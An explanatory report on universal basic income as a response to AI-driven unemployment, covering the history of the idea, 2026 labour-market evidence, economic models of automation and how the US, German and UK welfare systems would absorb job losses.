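# Universal basic income and AI-driven unemployment: how national welfare systems might respond to automation

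## What is a universal basic income, and why is it linked to automation?

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every member of a population, with no work requirement and no means test (a rule that limits a benefit to people whose income or wealth is below a set level). No country pays a UBI large enough to live on. Writers have defended such payments since the 1790s, at first as each person's share in the land and later as a remedy for poverty. Interest today comes mostly from the worry that computers and robots may take over so much paid work that wages no longer support most households.

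The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an educational charity, publishes the definition closest to a consensus. *About basic income* lists five features of the payment. It is periodic, so a single grant at the age of eighteen does not count. It is paid in cash, which rules out vouchers and free services. It goes to each individual rather than to the household. It is universal, so nobody has to be poor to receive it. It is also unconditional, so nobody has to be working or looking for work.

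This definition sets no amount. Torry (2024), in *Basic Income*, adds that it leaves open who counts as "all" and how often a "periodic" payment should come, so a government would still have to decide whether children get the adult rate and how long a newcomer must wait. A full basic income covers basic needs, at or above the poverty line; a partial one pays less. Iran has a partial scheme, and Mongolia ran one from 2010 to 2012. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a state fund, averaging about $1,600 in 2019 dollars, far below subsistence.

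People use the name loosely. The IMF (2018) noted that "universal basic income" experiments included payments to a selected group of unemployed people in Finland, to adults in Kenya for twelve years, and to randomly chosen households in California. Stanford Basic Income Lab's *What is Basic Income?* uses a separate term, guaranteed income, for unconditional cash that goes only to some residents, typically those below an income threshold.

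### Two neighbouring schemes

A guaranteed minimum income tops people up to a floor. A negative income tax makes a payment that is largest for people with no income and withdraws it gradually as income rises. The differences are easiest to see with invented figures. Suppose that the average wage is $48,000 a year and that the government wants nobody to live on less than $12,000. Under the negative income tax, it withdraws 30 cents of the payment for each dollar earned, so that

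payment = $12,000 − 0.3 × earnings.

The payment reaches zero at earnings of $40,000. Above that, the person pays tax at the same 30% rate. Under the UBI, everyone receives $12,000 and pays 30% tax on all earnings.

| Scheme | Person earning nothing | Person earning $48,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed minimum income | Receives $12,000 | Receives nothing; pays tax towards the scheme |
| Negative income tax | Receives $12,000 | Receives nothing; pays $2,400; keeps $45,600 |
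| Universal basic income | Receives $12,000 | Receives $12,000; pays $14,400; keeps $45,600 |

If the person with no earnings takes a part-time job paying $10,000, the state cuts their top-up under the guaranteed minimum income to $2,000, so they still have $12,000. Under either of the other schemes, their total income rises to $19,000.

The negative income tax and the UBI therefore leave both people with the same money, but the UBI moves more of it back and forth. It sends the average earner $12,000 and takes back $14,400. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, objects to this approach, arguing in a passage quoted in Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs* that governments should avoid making transfers to the people they tax. However, a negative income tax requires the state to know what each person earns, which can delay payments. Econlib describes a design in which people file annual or perhaps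 quarterly returns. Someone who loses a job in spring could wait months for the payment to adjust, whereas a UBI would already be arriving.

Governments have sometimes used the term "basic income" for payments that shrink as recipients earn more. Ontario's "basic income" pilot paid a single person up to $16,989 a year, minus half of any earnings, so someone earning about $34,000 received nothing. According to an explainer from the London School of Economics, this was not a basic income, because couples received a joint amount and earnings reduced the payment.

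The table also shows why it matters where the money comes from. If the average earner loses their job, the government can no longer tax their wages. Under either the UBI or the negative income tax, it stops collecting $2,400 net and starts paying out $12,000, which leaves its budget $14,400 worse off.

### How wages hold up the welfare state

Existing welfare states face the same exposure on a larger scale because much of their money comes from wages, through income tax and the contributions that workers and employers pay on each salary. Those contributions finance social insurance, which provides benefits such as unemployment pay and pensions that workers earn and mainly fund through their wages.

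People also qualify for many benefits through employment. To claim unemployment pay, a person usually needs a record of past work, and in many countries the amount depends on past earnings. A graduate who never finds a first job generally has no claim. People without a sufficient record fall back on means-tested assistance, which is often lower and which they may lose if they have savings or a working partner. Some benefits, such as child benefit in many countries, do not depend on work. In the United States, health insurance often comes with a job. In September 2026, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told reporters at the White House that robots would bring everyone better medical care, and one of them called back, "Not if they haven't got a job" (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*).

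The labour share is the part of national income paid to people for their work. Most of the rest goes to owners of assets such as companies, buildings and machines, and is called the capital share. The labour share can fall without wages falling. Suppose an economy has an income of 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. If income grows to 150 while the labour share drops to 40%, workers still receive 60 in total, and owners receive 90. If the labour share drops to 30%, workers receive only 45, even though the economy has grown by half. In that case, a state that mainly taxes wages would lose revenue while more of its citizens needed help.

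### The automation argument

The case for a UBI as a response to AI starts from that possibility. If machines take over a growing share of the work, employers need less labour for each unit of output, and wages make up a smaller share of national income. Output keeps growing because the machines are productive, but households that can no longer rely on wages need another source of income to buy what the economy produces.

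Automation can reduce people's income from wages without causing mass unemployment. In Basic Income Today's *AI is coming for our jobs!*, Karl Widerquist, a philosopher at Georgetown University in Qatar, expects displaced professionals to crowd into poorly paid work, which would push down pay there too. On this view, the unemployment rate could look healthy for some time even as wages became a weaker source of income, as the argument for a basic income assumes.

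Other economists doubt that labour will lose its place in the economy. David Autor of MIT expects AI to create new and better jobs for middle-skill workers, and has calculated that 60% of today's jobs did not exist 80 years ago. Martin Ford, the futurist who wrote *Rise of the Robots*, argues that workers could move to new work in the past because earlier technologies did not replace human thinking. History cannot settle this disagreement, because Ford disputes that the precedent applies to AI.

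Ford also makes an economic argument for a basic income. Machines can make the goods, but "people have to have money to buy it", and without customers the automated economy stalls. According to figures in Quartz, the top tenth of American earners accounted for nearly half of consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025. Ford concludes that AI would badly damage demand if it took the jobs of professionals in that group. But the same figures weaken the argument, because they suggest that an economy can run largely on the spending of a well-off minority, and owners of capital can spend and invest just as salaried professionals can. If so, the better reason for paying everyone else is that they need the income, whether or not companies need them as customers.

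The argument shows a need for some way to support people other than through wages, but it doesn't have to be a UBI. Public services, state-funded jobs or shares in companies might also meet that need.

### Insurance or a share of the gains

Supporters of a UBI have two aims, which favor different designs. In *AI, the Future of Work*, written for BIEN, Mureithi (2026) distinguishes between a basic income as a safety net for people who lose their jobs to AI and as a way to give everyone part of the wealth that AI creates.

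Insurance would start when jobs disappear, go to the people who lost them, and bear some relation to their lost pay. A UBI works badly as insurance because the average earner in the example above would drop from $45,600 to $12,000, while a neighbour still in work would keep receiving the same $12,000. A UBI is better suited to sharing the gains from automation, since it goes to everyone and can rise with profits or output. Sharing the gains can also be justified without job losses. Fortune (2026) reported that President Donald Trump seemed to have something like this in mind in June 2026, when he spoke of AI companies "giving back something to the public".

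In Germany, the case for a basic income depends heavily on the government's aim. According to Mureithi, Andrea Nahles, who heads the Federal Employment Agency, estimates that AI could eliminate about 800,000 jobs over fifteen years and that a similar number may appear. If those estimates are right, the aim of insuring workers against job loss supports retraining and temporary income, but hardly a permanent payment to the whole population. The estimates don't affect the case for sharing the gains from automation. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has nonetheless said that basic income deserves serious consideration, and his digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has made the insurance argument by suggesting that it could cushion the disruption.

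### From land to machines

The oldest proposals were for sharing the value of land. In his 1797 pamphlet *Agrarian Justice*, Thomas Paine argued that the earth in its natural state was the common property of the human race. He held that farmers had a right to the value they added by cultivation, but that every landowner owed the community a ground-rent for the land itself. He proposed collecting this rent through a 10% tax on inheritances, with a higher rate for estates that passed to distant relatives. The fund would pay each person £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50, "rich or poor", as a right rather than as charity.

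Paine estimated that £1.3 billion of property in England would change hands by death about once every thirty years, or some £43 million a year, and that his levy would raise about £5.7 million annually. That was enough to pay 400,000 older people and 90,000 young adults, with a little left for the blind and lame. The scheme was not a UBI in BIEN's sense, since most adults would have received nothing in most years. Divided equally among the whole population, which Paine put at seven and a half million, the fund would have come to about fifteen shillings each a year.

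The English radical Thomas Spence thought the sums insulting. In *The Rights of Infants*, published the same year, he proposed that each parish should own its land, rent it to the highest bidder, pay its public expenses from the rents and divide the surplus equally every quarter among all its inhabitants, "from a day old to the extremest age". He guessed that the surplus would be two-thirds of the rents. Apart from the rule that the head of each family would collect the shares, this is recognisably a universal basic income. Spence also expected it to change politics. People would watch how officials spent the money because every saving would raise their dividend, whereas a fixed stipend would make them careless about public affairs.

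Automation entered the debate in the United States in the 1960s. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon B. Johnson a memorandum on what it called cybernation, the automation of production. The committee warned that the "traditional link between jobs and incomes is being broken" (quoted in *Getting Paid in Our Jobless Future*) and argued that society should therefore provide every individual and family with an adequate income as a matter of right. It also argued, as Ford later would, that as long as jobs remained the main way of distributing purchasing power, they would hold back what machines could produce (reproduced in X-Ray Delta's *A Warning from the Past*). The mass unemployment the committee expected did not arrive in the following decades.

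The proposal that got furthest in Washington, the negative income tax, came instead from the free-market economist Milton Friedman. According to Zamora Vargas, in *Welfare without the Welfare State*, Friedman worked it out in the early 1940s and published it in *Capitalism and Freedom* in 1962. It appealed to people because it could replace an intrusive welfare bureaucracy with a tax return. The idea led to large experiments, and President Richard Nixon proposed a related plan for families, but Congress approved a guaranteed minimum only for the elderly and disabled. In the mid-1970s Congress chose the Earned Income Tax Credit instead, which again tied support to employment by supplementing only the incomes of people with earnings.

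The Stanford Basic Income Lab attributes the revival of American interest in basic income around 2016 mainly to fear of automation, and points to Ford's 2015 book. Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur, then campaigned in the 2020 Democratic presidential primaries on a "Freedom Dividend" of $1,000 a month for every adult citizen.

By 2026 the heads of AI companies were among the best-known voices on the subject. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives a UBI conditional support. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he first calls for better measurement of job losses and for policies that slow them, such as tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. He thinks long-term income support for "a significant fraction of the labor force" is likely to be necessary only if AI permanently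 reduces the demand for labour. The mechanisms he names include universal capital accounts and a UBI funded by taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax. Anthropic's framework, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, follows the same order, with expanded unemployment insurance for a serious but lesser shock and basic income as a possibility if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. These proposals mostly serve the insurance aim, although Amodei also writes that the central problem of a fast-growing AI economy will be finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits.

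In April 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that a "universal high income", paid through federal cheques, was the best answer to unemployment caused by AI (The Washington Times, 2026). He added that this would not cause inflation, because AI and robots would increase the supply of goods and services by far more than the money supply grew. Prices need not rise if output keeps pace with spending, but the extra output would have to arrive no later than the cheques, and robots cannot increase the supply of some things, such as land in city centres. Widerquist (2026), in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, accepts that Musk's prediction is possible but calls it "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking". Musk's post did not specify the size of the payment or a tax to fund it, and did not make clear whether the cheques would go to everyone or only to people whom AI had put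 out of work.

Some supporters of basic income distrust such backing. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, warns that a guaranteed payment could buy public acceptance of disruption while ownership of the technology stays concentrated. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and for years a prominent advocate of a UBI, has moved towards the idea of giving citizens an ownership stake in AI.

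## How much work is AI displacing, and how far could it go?

By late 2026 AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States, where researchers have unusually detailed data. The unemployment rate fell to 4% in November, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). There is better evidence that AI is leading employers to hire fewer young people into occupations where it can do much of the work. How far displacement goes depends largely on how many tasks will still need a person, and economists disagree widely about that.

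### What employers announce

Many news reports about AI and layoffs rely on Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs and tallies the cuts that US employers announce. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports the firm's latest count, in which employers cited AI for 20,992 cuts in November, 28% of the month's total. They cited it for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. Over the same months, announced cuts for all reasons fell 41% to 692,510, according to the firm's own report (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). AI's share rose from about 5% to 21%, partly because cuts for all other reasons halved.

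The number of job cuts linked to AI is small compared with ordinary turnover in the labour market. *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that new claims for unemployment benefit recently fell to 181,000 in a week, the lowest since 1969. That is still more than the number of job cuts employers had linked to AI in eleven months. Employers also announced plans to hire 678,188 people in 2026, 36% more than the year before, although about 72% of those jobs were seasonal.

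Employers may not give their real reasons for cutting jobs. A company that hired too many people, or is losing customers, may prefer to tell investors that automation has made it more efficient. People can also lose their jobs because of AI that doesn't do their work, if a company cuts its payroll to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, made this point in a remark quoted in the Fortune article *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

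The monthly numbers also swing too sharply to reflect changes in what AI can do. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October and nearly 21,000 in November. Procter & Gamble may account for much of the November jump. The company, based in Ohio, named AI among its reasons for planning to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30%, and announced cuts in Ohio rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier. The plan runs to 2030, so many of the affected workers are presumably still in their jobs.

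But layoff announcements leave out some displacement, because employers can also cut jobs by not filling vacancies or not replacing people who leave. Economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs have tried to estimate the whole effect. As of June 2026, they put AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries, or about 130,000 a year, compared with roughly 160 million US payroll jobs.

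Goldman also counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, and estimated that construction connected with data centres employed 319,000 more people than its normal trend would imply. The difference between these figures does not show AI's net effect on jobs. Lichtenberg points out that the first leaves out hiring freezes, that the second is an estimated departure from a trend, and that the building work ends when the data centres are complete. The jobs also suit different people, since few laid-off graphic designers can start work as electricians.

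### What payrolls and surveys show

Payroll records avoid the problem of stated reasons because they show whom companies employ. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to compare employment across occupations with different exposure to AI. Exposure broadly means how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or help with. The paper's August 2026 revision covers millions of workers up to June 2026 and finds no evidence of economy-wide job displacement. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

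The 19% gap compares young workers' employment in exposed occupations with that in less exposed ones, and is not the share who lost their jobs to AI. If employment in both groups started at 100 and rose to 110 in the less exposed occupations, a 19% gap would put it at about 89 in the exposed ones. The gap arose mainly because companies hired fewer young people. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

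The gap seems to be growing. It was about 15% in July 2025 under the revised method, according to Leng Mou (2026) on the Chinese news site Huxiu. The 16% in the November 2025 version is not directly comparable because that calculation controlled for shocks to individual firms.

Whether AI caused the gap is less certain. The gap persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms, and when they control for remote work and for exposure to higher interest rates. But it shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Part of the gap also opened before generative AI. The researchers call their results early, descriptive indicators rather than causal estimates.

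Household survey data are more reassuring. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined the summer of 2026 using the Current Population Survey, the source of the official US unemployment rate. Recent graduates' unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without a degree. Including those who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

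Both results can be right. If a graduate can't find a programming job and works in a café instead, employment falls in an occupation exposed to AI, but the graduate is not unemployed. The comparison groups also differ. If AI made work harder to find for older graduates too, a comparison with them would understate its effect. The survey is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment, but weaker evidence that graduates are getting the jobs they trained for.

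French data also suggest an effect on hiring. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that since the end of 2022 permanent hires of young people had fallen more in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. Contract terminations also fell, and total employment at firms that reported intensive use of AI did not differ significantly from that at other firms. This pattern favours people who already have jobs over those looking for a first one.

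People who lose a job to AI may struggle to recover. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that displaced workers aged 35 and over fare worst, with job searches about five weeks longer.

Studies disagree about how AI affects pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Anthropic's AI, Claude, to do. After 2023, real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the heavily exposed occupations, with no detectable loss of employment. They estimate the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead found that employers adjusted employment rather than base pay.

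AI may not explain all of the Apollo result. The estimated effect was largest among service workers, at 24.3%, and absent among top earners, even though office professionals are among the heaviest users of AI. Low-paid Americans also received unusually large raises during the labour shortages of 2021 and 2022, and the end of those raises could look like an effect of AI.

All these studies describe an economy in which most workplaces do not use AI. In the Census Bureau survey that Goldman cites, 25% of US establishments used it, though the share was above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*) attribute the modest economic effects so far partly to slow adoption and the time that companies need to reorganise their work. Later effects could therefore be larger than those seen in 2026.

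### How automation adds and removes jobs

Economists often analyse automation with a model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out in papers from 2018 and 2019. It treats production as a collection of tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. Automation has a displacement effect, because machines take over tasks that people did. It also has a productivity effect, because lower costs lead customers to buy more, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do. New tasks may also appear in which people have an advantage.

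Suppose a firm employs 100 people to draw up contracts, and each contract involves ten tasks that take equal time. AI takes over four of the tasks, and the firm adds a new one for people, checking the AI's drafts, which takes as long as each of the others. At the original volume of business, the firm now needs 70 people, and running the AI costs as much as ten salaries. The cost of a contract therefore falls by a fifth, and the firm lowers its price to match.

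| Staff needed | Customers buy 20% more contracts | Customers buy 60% more contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 |
| After AI takes four tasks | 60 | 60 |
| After sales grow | 72 | 96 |
| After the new task is added | 84 | 112 |

The same technology destroys 16 jobs in one market and creates 12 in the other. Employment holds steady if sales grow by about 43%, but without the new task they would have to grow by 67%. Wages fall from 100% of the firm's costs to 87.5% in both markets, so labour's share can decline even in a firm that is hiring.

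The price of the AI also matters. If it cost 28 salaries, a contract would cost 98 instead of 100, and customers would have little reason to buy more. The firm would still replace people, but employment would settle only a little above 70. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation, where the technology is just good enough to replace workers but saves too little to create much demand for them elsewhere. A more productive AI can therefore be better for employment, as long as enough tasks still need people.

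Customers who save money on contracts can spend it elsewhere in the economy, so the new jobs need not be at the same firm. The head of Germany's employment agency estimates that AI may create about as many jobs as it eliminates, which in effect assumes that these forces will balance. Autor's figure for jobs that did not exist 80 years ago shows how much employment new tasks have created in the past. But AI might learn the new tasks too, perhaps before many people have trained for them.

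### From tool to full automation

Growiec and colleagues distinguish three cases. AI may remain a tool in people's hands, it may take over some essential tasks entirely, or it may take over all of them. In their model, machines and computers need instructions, which come from people, from AI or from both. If the two kinds of instruction start with equal weight, and each earns roughly what it adds to output, their equations imply that

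AI's income ÷ workers' income = (amount of AI work ÷ amount of human work)^ω.

The exponent ω (omega) is negative if AI work and human work depend on each other, and positive if AI can do the work alone. Suppose AI work and human work start out equal, and AI work then grows a hundredfold. If ω is −1, AI's income falls to a hundredth of the workers' income, because AI work becomes so plentiful that its price collapses while people remain scarce. If ω is 0.5, AI's income is ten times the workers' income.

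If AI remains a tool, labour keeps a stable share of national income in the long run, and average wages can grow with the economy. Individual occupations may still shrink, since one lawyer with good software can do the work of several.

If AI automates only some tasks, the outcome depends on which tasks remain and how many people can do them. If AI handles nine of the ten tasks in a contract and the tenth is advising an anxious client, the firm can't produce more contracts than its advisers can handle. If few people can advise well, their pay could rise steeply and increase labour's share of the firm's income. If almost anyone can do it, the people displaced from the other nine tasks will compete for the tenth and push its pay down. Average wages could rise in this case while many workers become poorer.

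Under full automation, where machines can do every economically important task without human help, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Growiec and colleagues expect nearly all income eventually to go to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots, because AI software can be copied cheaply while the hardware that runs it remains scarce. Employers would have no economic reason to pay a person more than the cost of a machine that did the same work. If the machine cost $5 an hour, they would pay a person at most $5, and that limit would fall as computing became cheaper. Some customers might still pay extra for a human nurse or musician. Machines might also replace manual workers later than office workers if robots remained scarce.

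As the labour share falls, the distribution of income becomes more like the distribution of capital, which is far less equal. Growiec and colleagues cite a Gini coefficient of 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything. The figure is 0.75 for wealth and exceeds 0.9 for ownership of publicly traded shares. They also cite research finding that AI development is already lowering the labour share across European regions.

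### Low unemployment with falling wages

None of the three cases determines the unemployment rate, which also depends on how workers respond. For example, translators might earn $30 an hour when AI begins to do equivalent work for $12. Those without savings may accept $12, or compete for jobs in shops and warehouses, as Widerquist expects displaced professionals to do. Once they have all found work, unemployment is back to its original level, but wages are lower.

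Unemployment rises if something stops wages from falling. With a minimum wage of $15, no employer would hire a person to do what AI does for $12. Savings or unemployment benefits let people turn down poor offers and keep searching for a while. People who stop looking for work are not counted as unemployed, so the unemployment rate can fall even as fewer people have jobs. In November 2026, the US rate fell even though employers had cut 6,000 jobs, but the two figures come from separate surveys and a single month is weak evidence.

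### Economists' scenarios

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ enormously. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) places Acemoglu among the more cautious economists. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect about 20% of US work tasks and that companies would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With average cost savings of about 14% on these tasks, productivity would rise by only 0.7% over the decade. These assumptions date from an earlier generation of AI, and the result is sensitive to them. If automating 80% of the tasks AI could affect became profitable, the same calculation would give a rise of about 2.3%.

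*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate with much larger ones. Goldman Sachs has estimated that widespread adoption could raise global output by 7% over ten years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. At 30% a year, output would multiply nearly fourteenfold in ten years.

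So-so automation shows that jobs can disappear even when growth is slow, and fast growth doesn't guarantee high wages either. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh examine wages in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task people can. In their model, automation starts with the simplest tasks and moves to more complex ones. Wages may rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks left for people, but they collapse if human abilities have a limit and AI passes it. Wages can fall even before that if automation displaces workers faster than investment creates the equipment and workplaces to employ them.

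In a later, less hopeful paper (2025) on an economy with AGI, Restrepo argues that a person's work would be worth what it costs to reproduce it with computing power, and that labour's share of income would tend towards zero. People might keep working, and might even earn more than now, but they would receive almost none of the additional income from growth.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, contrasts explosive growth with a future in which bottlenecks limit growth. If software makes up 2% of the economy's costs, making it free saves only about 2% directly, because people still have to build houses and care for patients. As long as such bottlenecks require human labour, they also support wages. These economists therefore disagree mostly about whether AI and robots will remove the last bottlenecks, and how soon. Payroll data from 2026 can't resolve this disagreement, because they come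 from an economy in which people still do most of the work.

Goldman's forecast for jobs lies between the extremes. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joseph Briggs, an economist at the bank, expects most of the layoffs to come in a recession, because companies have historically held off automation layoffs until downturns. In the meantime, Goldman expects hiring and firing to stay low for another year, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If Briggs is right, the quiet labour market of 2026 is a poor guide to the next recession, when many of these workers could need support just as tax revenue falls.

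## How well can existing welfare systems absorb AI job losses?

The welfare systems of the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom can support an unemployed office worker for some months. Governments designed them for people who lose a job and soon find another, so they would cope better with a recession than with a lasting fall in the demand for labour. They also do little for people who never get hired, although the best evidence so far of AI's effects concerns hiring.

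### One office worker in three countries

Andrea Nahles, the head of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, expects AI to hit analytical jobs in insurance and banking harder than most, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Almanya’da yapay zekanın 15 yılda 800 bin işi değiştirmesi bekleniyor*. The table shows what an insurance analyst would receive after a layoff, at 2026 rates and on a typical salary for each country. The analyst is 35, lives alone, has no children and has spent ten years in the same job.

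| Place and salary | First benefit | Share of gross pay | Duration | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, $60,000 | $577 a week | 50% | 26 weeks | Food aid and a small means-tested cash grant |
| Florida, $60,000 | $275 a week | 24% | 12 weeks | Food aid |
| Germany, €48,000 | About €1,600 a month | 40% | 12 months | €563 a month plus rent, means-tested |
| United Kingdom, £36,000 | £95.55 a week | 14% | 26 weeks | £424.90 a month plus help with rent, means-tested |

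Each American state runs its own unemployment insurance within federal rules. The analyst qualifies because they earned enough over roughly the past year and lost the job through no fault of their own. New York pays about half of previous wages, up to a cap that the analyst's salary is too low to reach. Florida uses a similar formula but caps benefits at $275 a week, and it pays for only 12 weeks when unemployment in the state is low. In total, the analyst could receive at most $15,000 in New York and $3,300 in Florida.

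After that, the United States has no general federal cash benefit for a jobless adult without children. Food stamps paid a single person at most $298 a month in the year to September 2026, and adults without dependants can usually claim them for only three months in three years unless they work or train for 80 hours a month. The analyst would also get public health insurance through Medicaid in New York, but not in Florida, which has not extended Medicaid to adults in this position. Under a 2025 federal law, most adults covered by such an extension must meet a similar 80-hour rule from January 2027.

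Germany's unemployment insurance pays 60% of previous net pay, or 67% for parents. Claimants need at least 12 months of contributions in the past 30 months, and two years of contributions entitle them to a year of benefit. Workers aged 58 or over can receive up to two years. The benefit is tax-free, so 40% of an analyst's gross pay amounts to about 60% of their previous take-home pay. Large employers often cut office jobs by offering severance pay to people who agree to leave, but someone who signs such an agreement can lose the first 12 weeks of benefit.

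The British system pays a flat rate regardless of previous earnings. New Style Jobseeker's Allowance requires National Insurance contributions from the past two to three years and pays about £2,500 in total over six months. The employer must also make a one-off redundancy payment, about £6,900 in this case. The main support is Universal Credit, which has no time limit. But someone with more than £16,000 in savings gets none of it, and a partner's earnings reduce it by 55 pence in the pound.

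People cut their spending more when unemployment benefits run out than when they lose their jobs. Ganong and Noel (2019), in *Consumer Spending during Unemployment*, tracked American bank accounts and found that spending fell by about 6% when unemployment began and by another 12% when benefits ended. Recipients knew the end date in advance, yet few had saved for it. If AI lengthens job searches, more people will run out of benefits.

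### What a lost job costs the budget

Each lost job reduces government revenue and increases spending on benefits. Suppose 100,000 German workers with the analyst's salary are out of work for a year. Each used to pay about €6,300 in income tax. Workers and employers together paid about 42.9% of salary towards pension, health, long-term care and unemployment insurance.

| | Per worker per year | 100,000 workers |
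|---|---|---|
| Lost income tax | €6,300 | €0.63 billion |
| Lost social contributions | €20,600 | €2.06 billion |
| Unemployment benefit | €19,300 | €1.93 billion |
| Total | €46,200 | €4.62 billion |

The total is 96% of the salaries these people used to earn. The employment agency also pays health and pension contributions for claimants, but that only moves money between public funds.

More than half of the cost is lost revenue, which continues after the insurance benefit expires. In the second year, someone with little savings might receive €563 a month plus €600 for rent, or about €14,000 over the year. The cost for 100,000 such people would still be about €4.1 billion. If they all had working partners who earned too much for them to qualify, the cost would fall to €2.7 billion, but only because their households would be supporting them instead.

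The state may recover some of the money through tax on employers' profits. Employing the analyst cost the firm about €58,200 a year, including its contributions. If AI does the work for €10,000, profit rises by €48,200, and German company taxes of about 30% bring in €14,400, or €1.4 billion for the 100,000 workers, less than a third of the first-year cost. This estimate assumes that the firm earns the extra profit in Germany and does not pass the saving on to customers, and it leaves out the value added tax lost because the workers spend less.

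The cost to the British government would be lower. Income tax and employer and employee National Insurance on a £36,000 salary come to about £11,200 a year. If analysts who lose their jobs receive only the six-month allowance, lost tax and benefits together would cost about £1.4 billion per 100,000 people in the first year. If they all claimed Universal Credit for the whole year with rent of £700 a month, the cost would be about £2.5 billion. The cost is lower because Britain taxes wages less and pays lower benefits, so British workers bear more of the loss themselves.

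A large shock could also exhaust unemployment insurance funds. Florida charges employers unemployment tax on only the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay. California, which has the same ceiling, still owed the federal government about $20 billion in 2025 for benefits it had paid during the pandemic, even though unemployment had been back near normal for years.

### Tools for a temporary shock

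Existing welfare tools have a better record than Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, suggests, but nearly all the evidence comes from economies where employers were still hiring. Wildberger has written that "the tools of the last thirty years cannot answer that challenge", as quoted in osna.fm's *German Digital Minister Warns AI Will Rapidly Reshape Germany’s Job Market*.

Unemployment insurance helps people maintain their spending when they lose their jobs. Gruber (1997), in *The Consumption Smoothing Benefits of Unemployment Insurance*, estimated that Americans who lost their jobs cut their food spending by about 7%, and would have cut it by 22% without the benefit. Governments limit how long it lasts partly because they fear that people will stop looking for work, but in Germany that effect is modest. Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender (2012), in *The Effects of Extended Unemployment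 Insurance over the Business Cycle*, found that each extra month of entitlement kept people out of work for only about a tenth of a month longer. By that estimate, a second year of benefit would lengthen the analyst's search by little more than a month. Extending the benefit is therefore a sensible first response to AI layoffs, but if no suitable job turns up, the analyst will be in the same position a year later.

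Short-time work keeps people in their jobs by cutting their hours. Under the German scheme, *Kurzarbeit*, the state normally replaces 60% of workers' lost net pay for up to a year. *Does Short-Time Work Save Jobs?* (Balleer, Gehrke and colleagues, 2016) estimates that it saved about 466,000 jobs in the recession of 2009. But an employer can use it only if the shortage of work is temporary, as when customers stop ordering for a while. A firm that has automated claims handling does not expect to need its claims handlers again, so it could not use the scheme for them.

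Preserving such jobs could even do harm. *Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions* (Giupponi and Landais, 2023) found that Italian firms using the country's scheme cut hours per worker by about 40% and kept many more people on. When the slump persisted, though, the subsidy held workers in weak firms and slowed the growth of stronger ones. Germany has two versions for permanent change. Workers who are losing their jobs can move to a "transfer company" for up to a year of support and job search. Since 2024, staff who need retraining to stay with their employer can draw a benefit at the same 60% rate while they train. Both versions depend on a job being available afterwards, either elsewhere or with the present employer.

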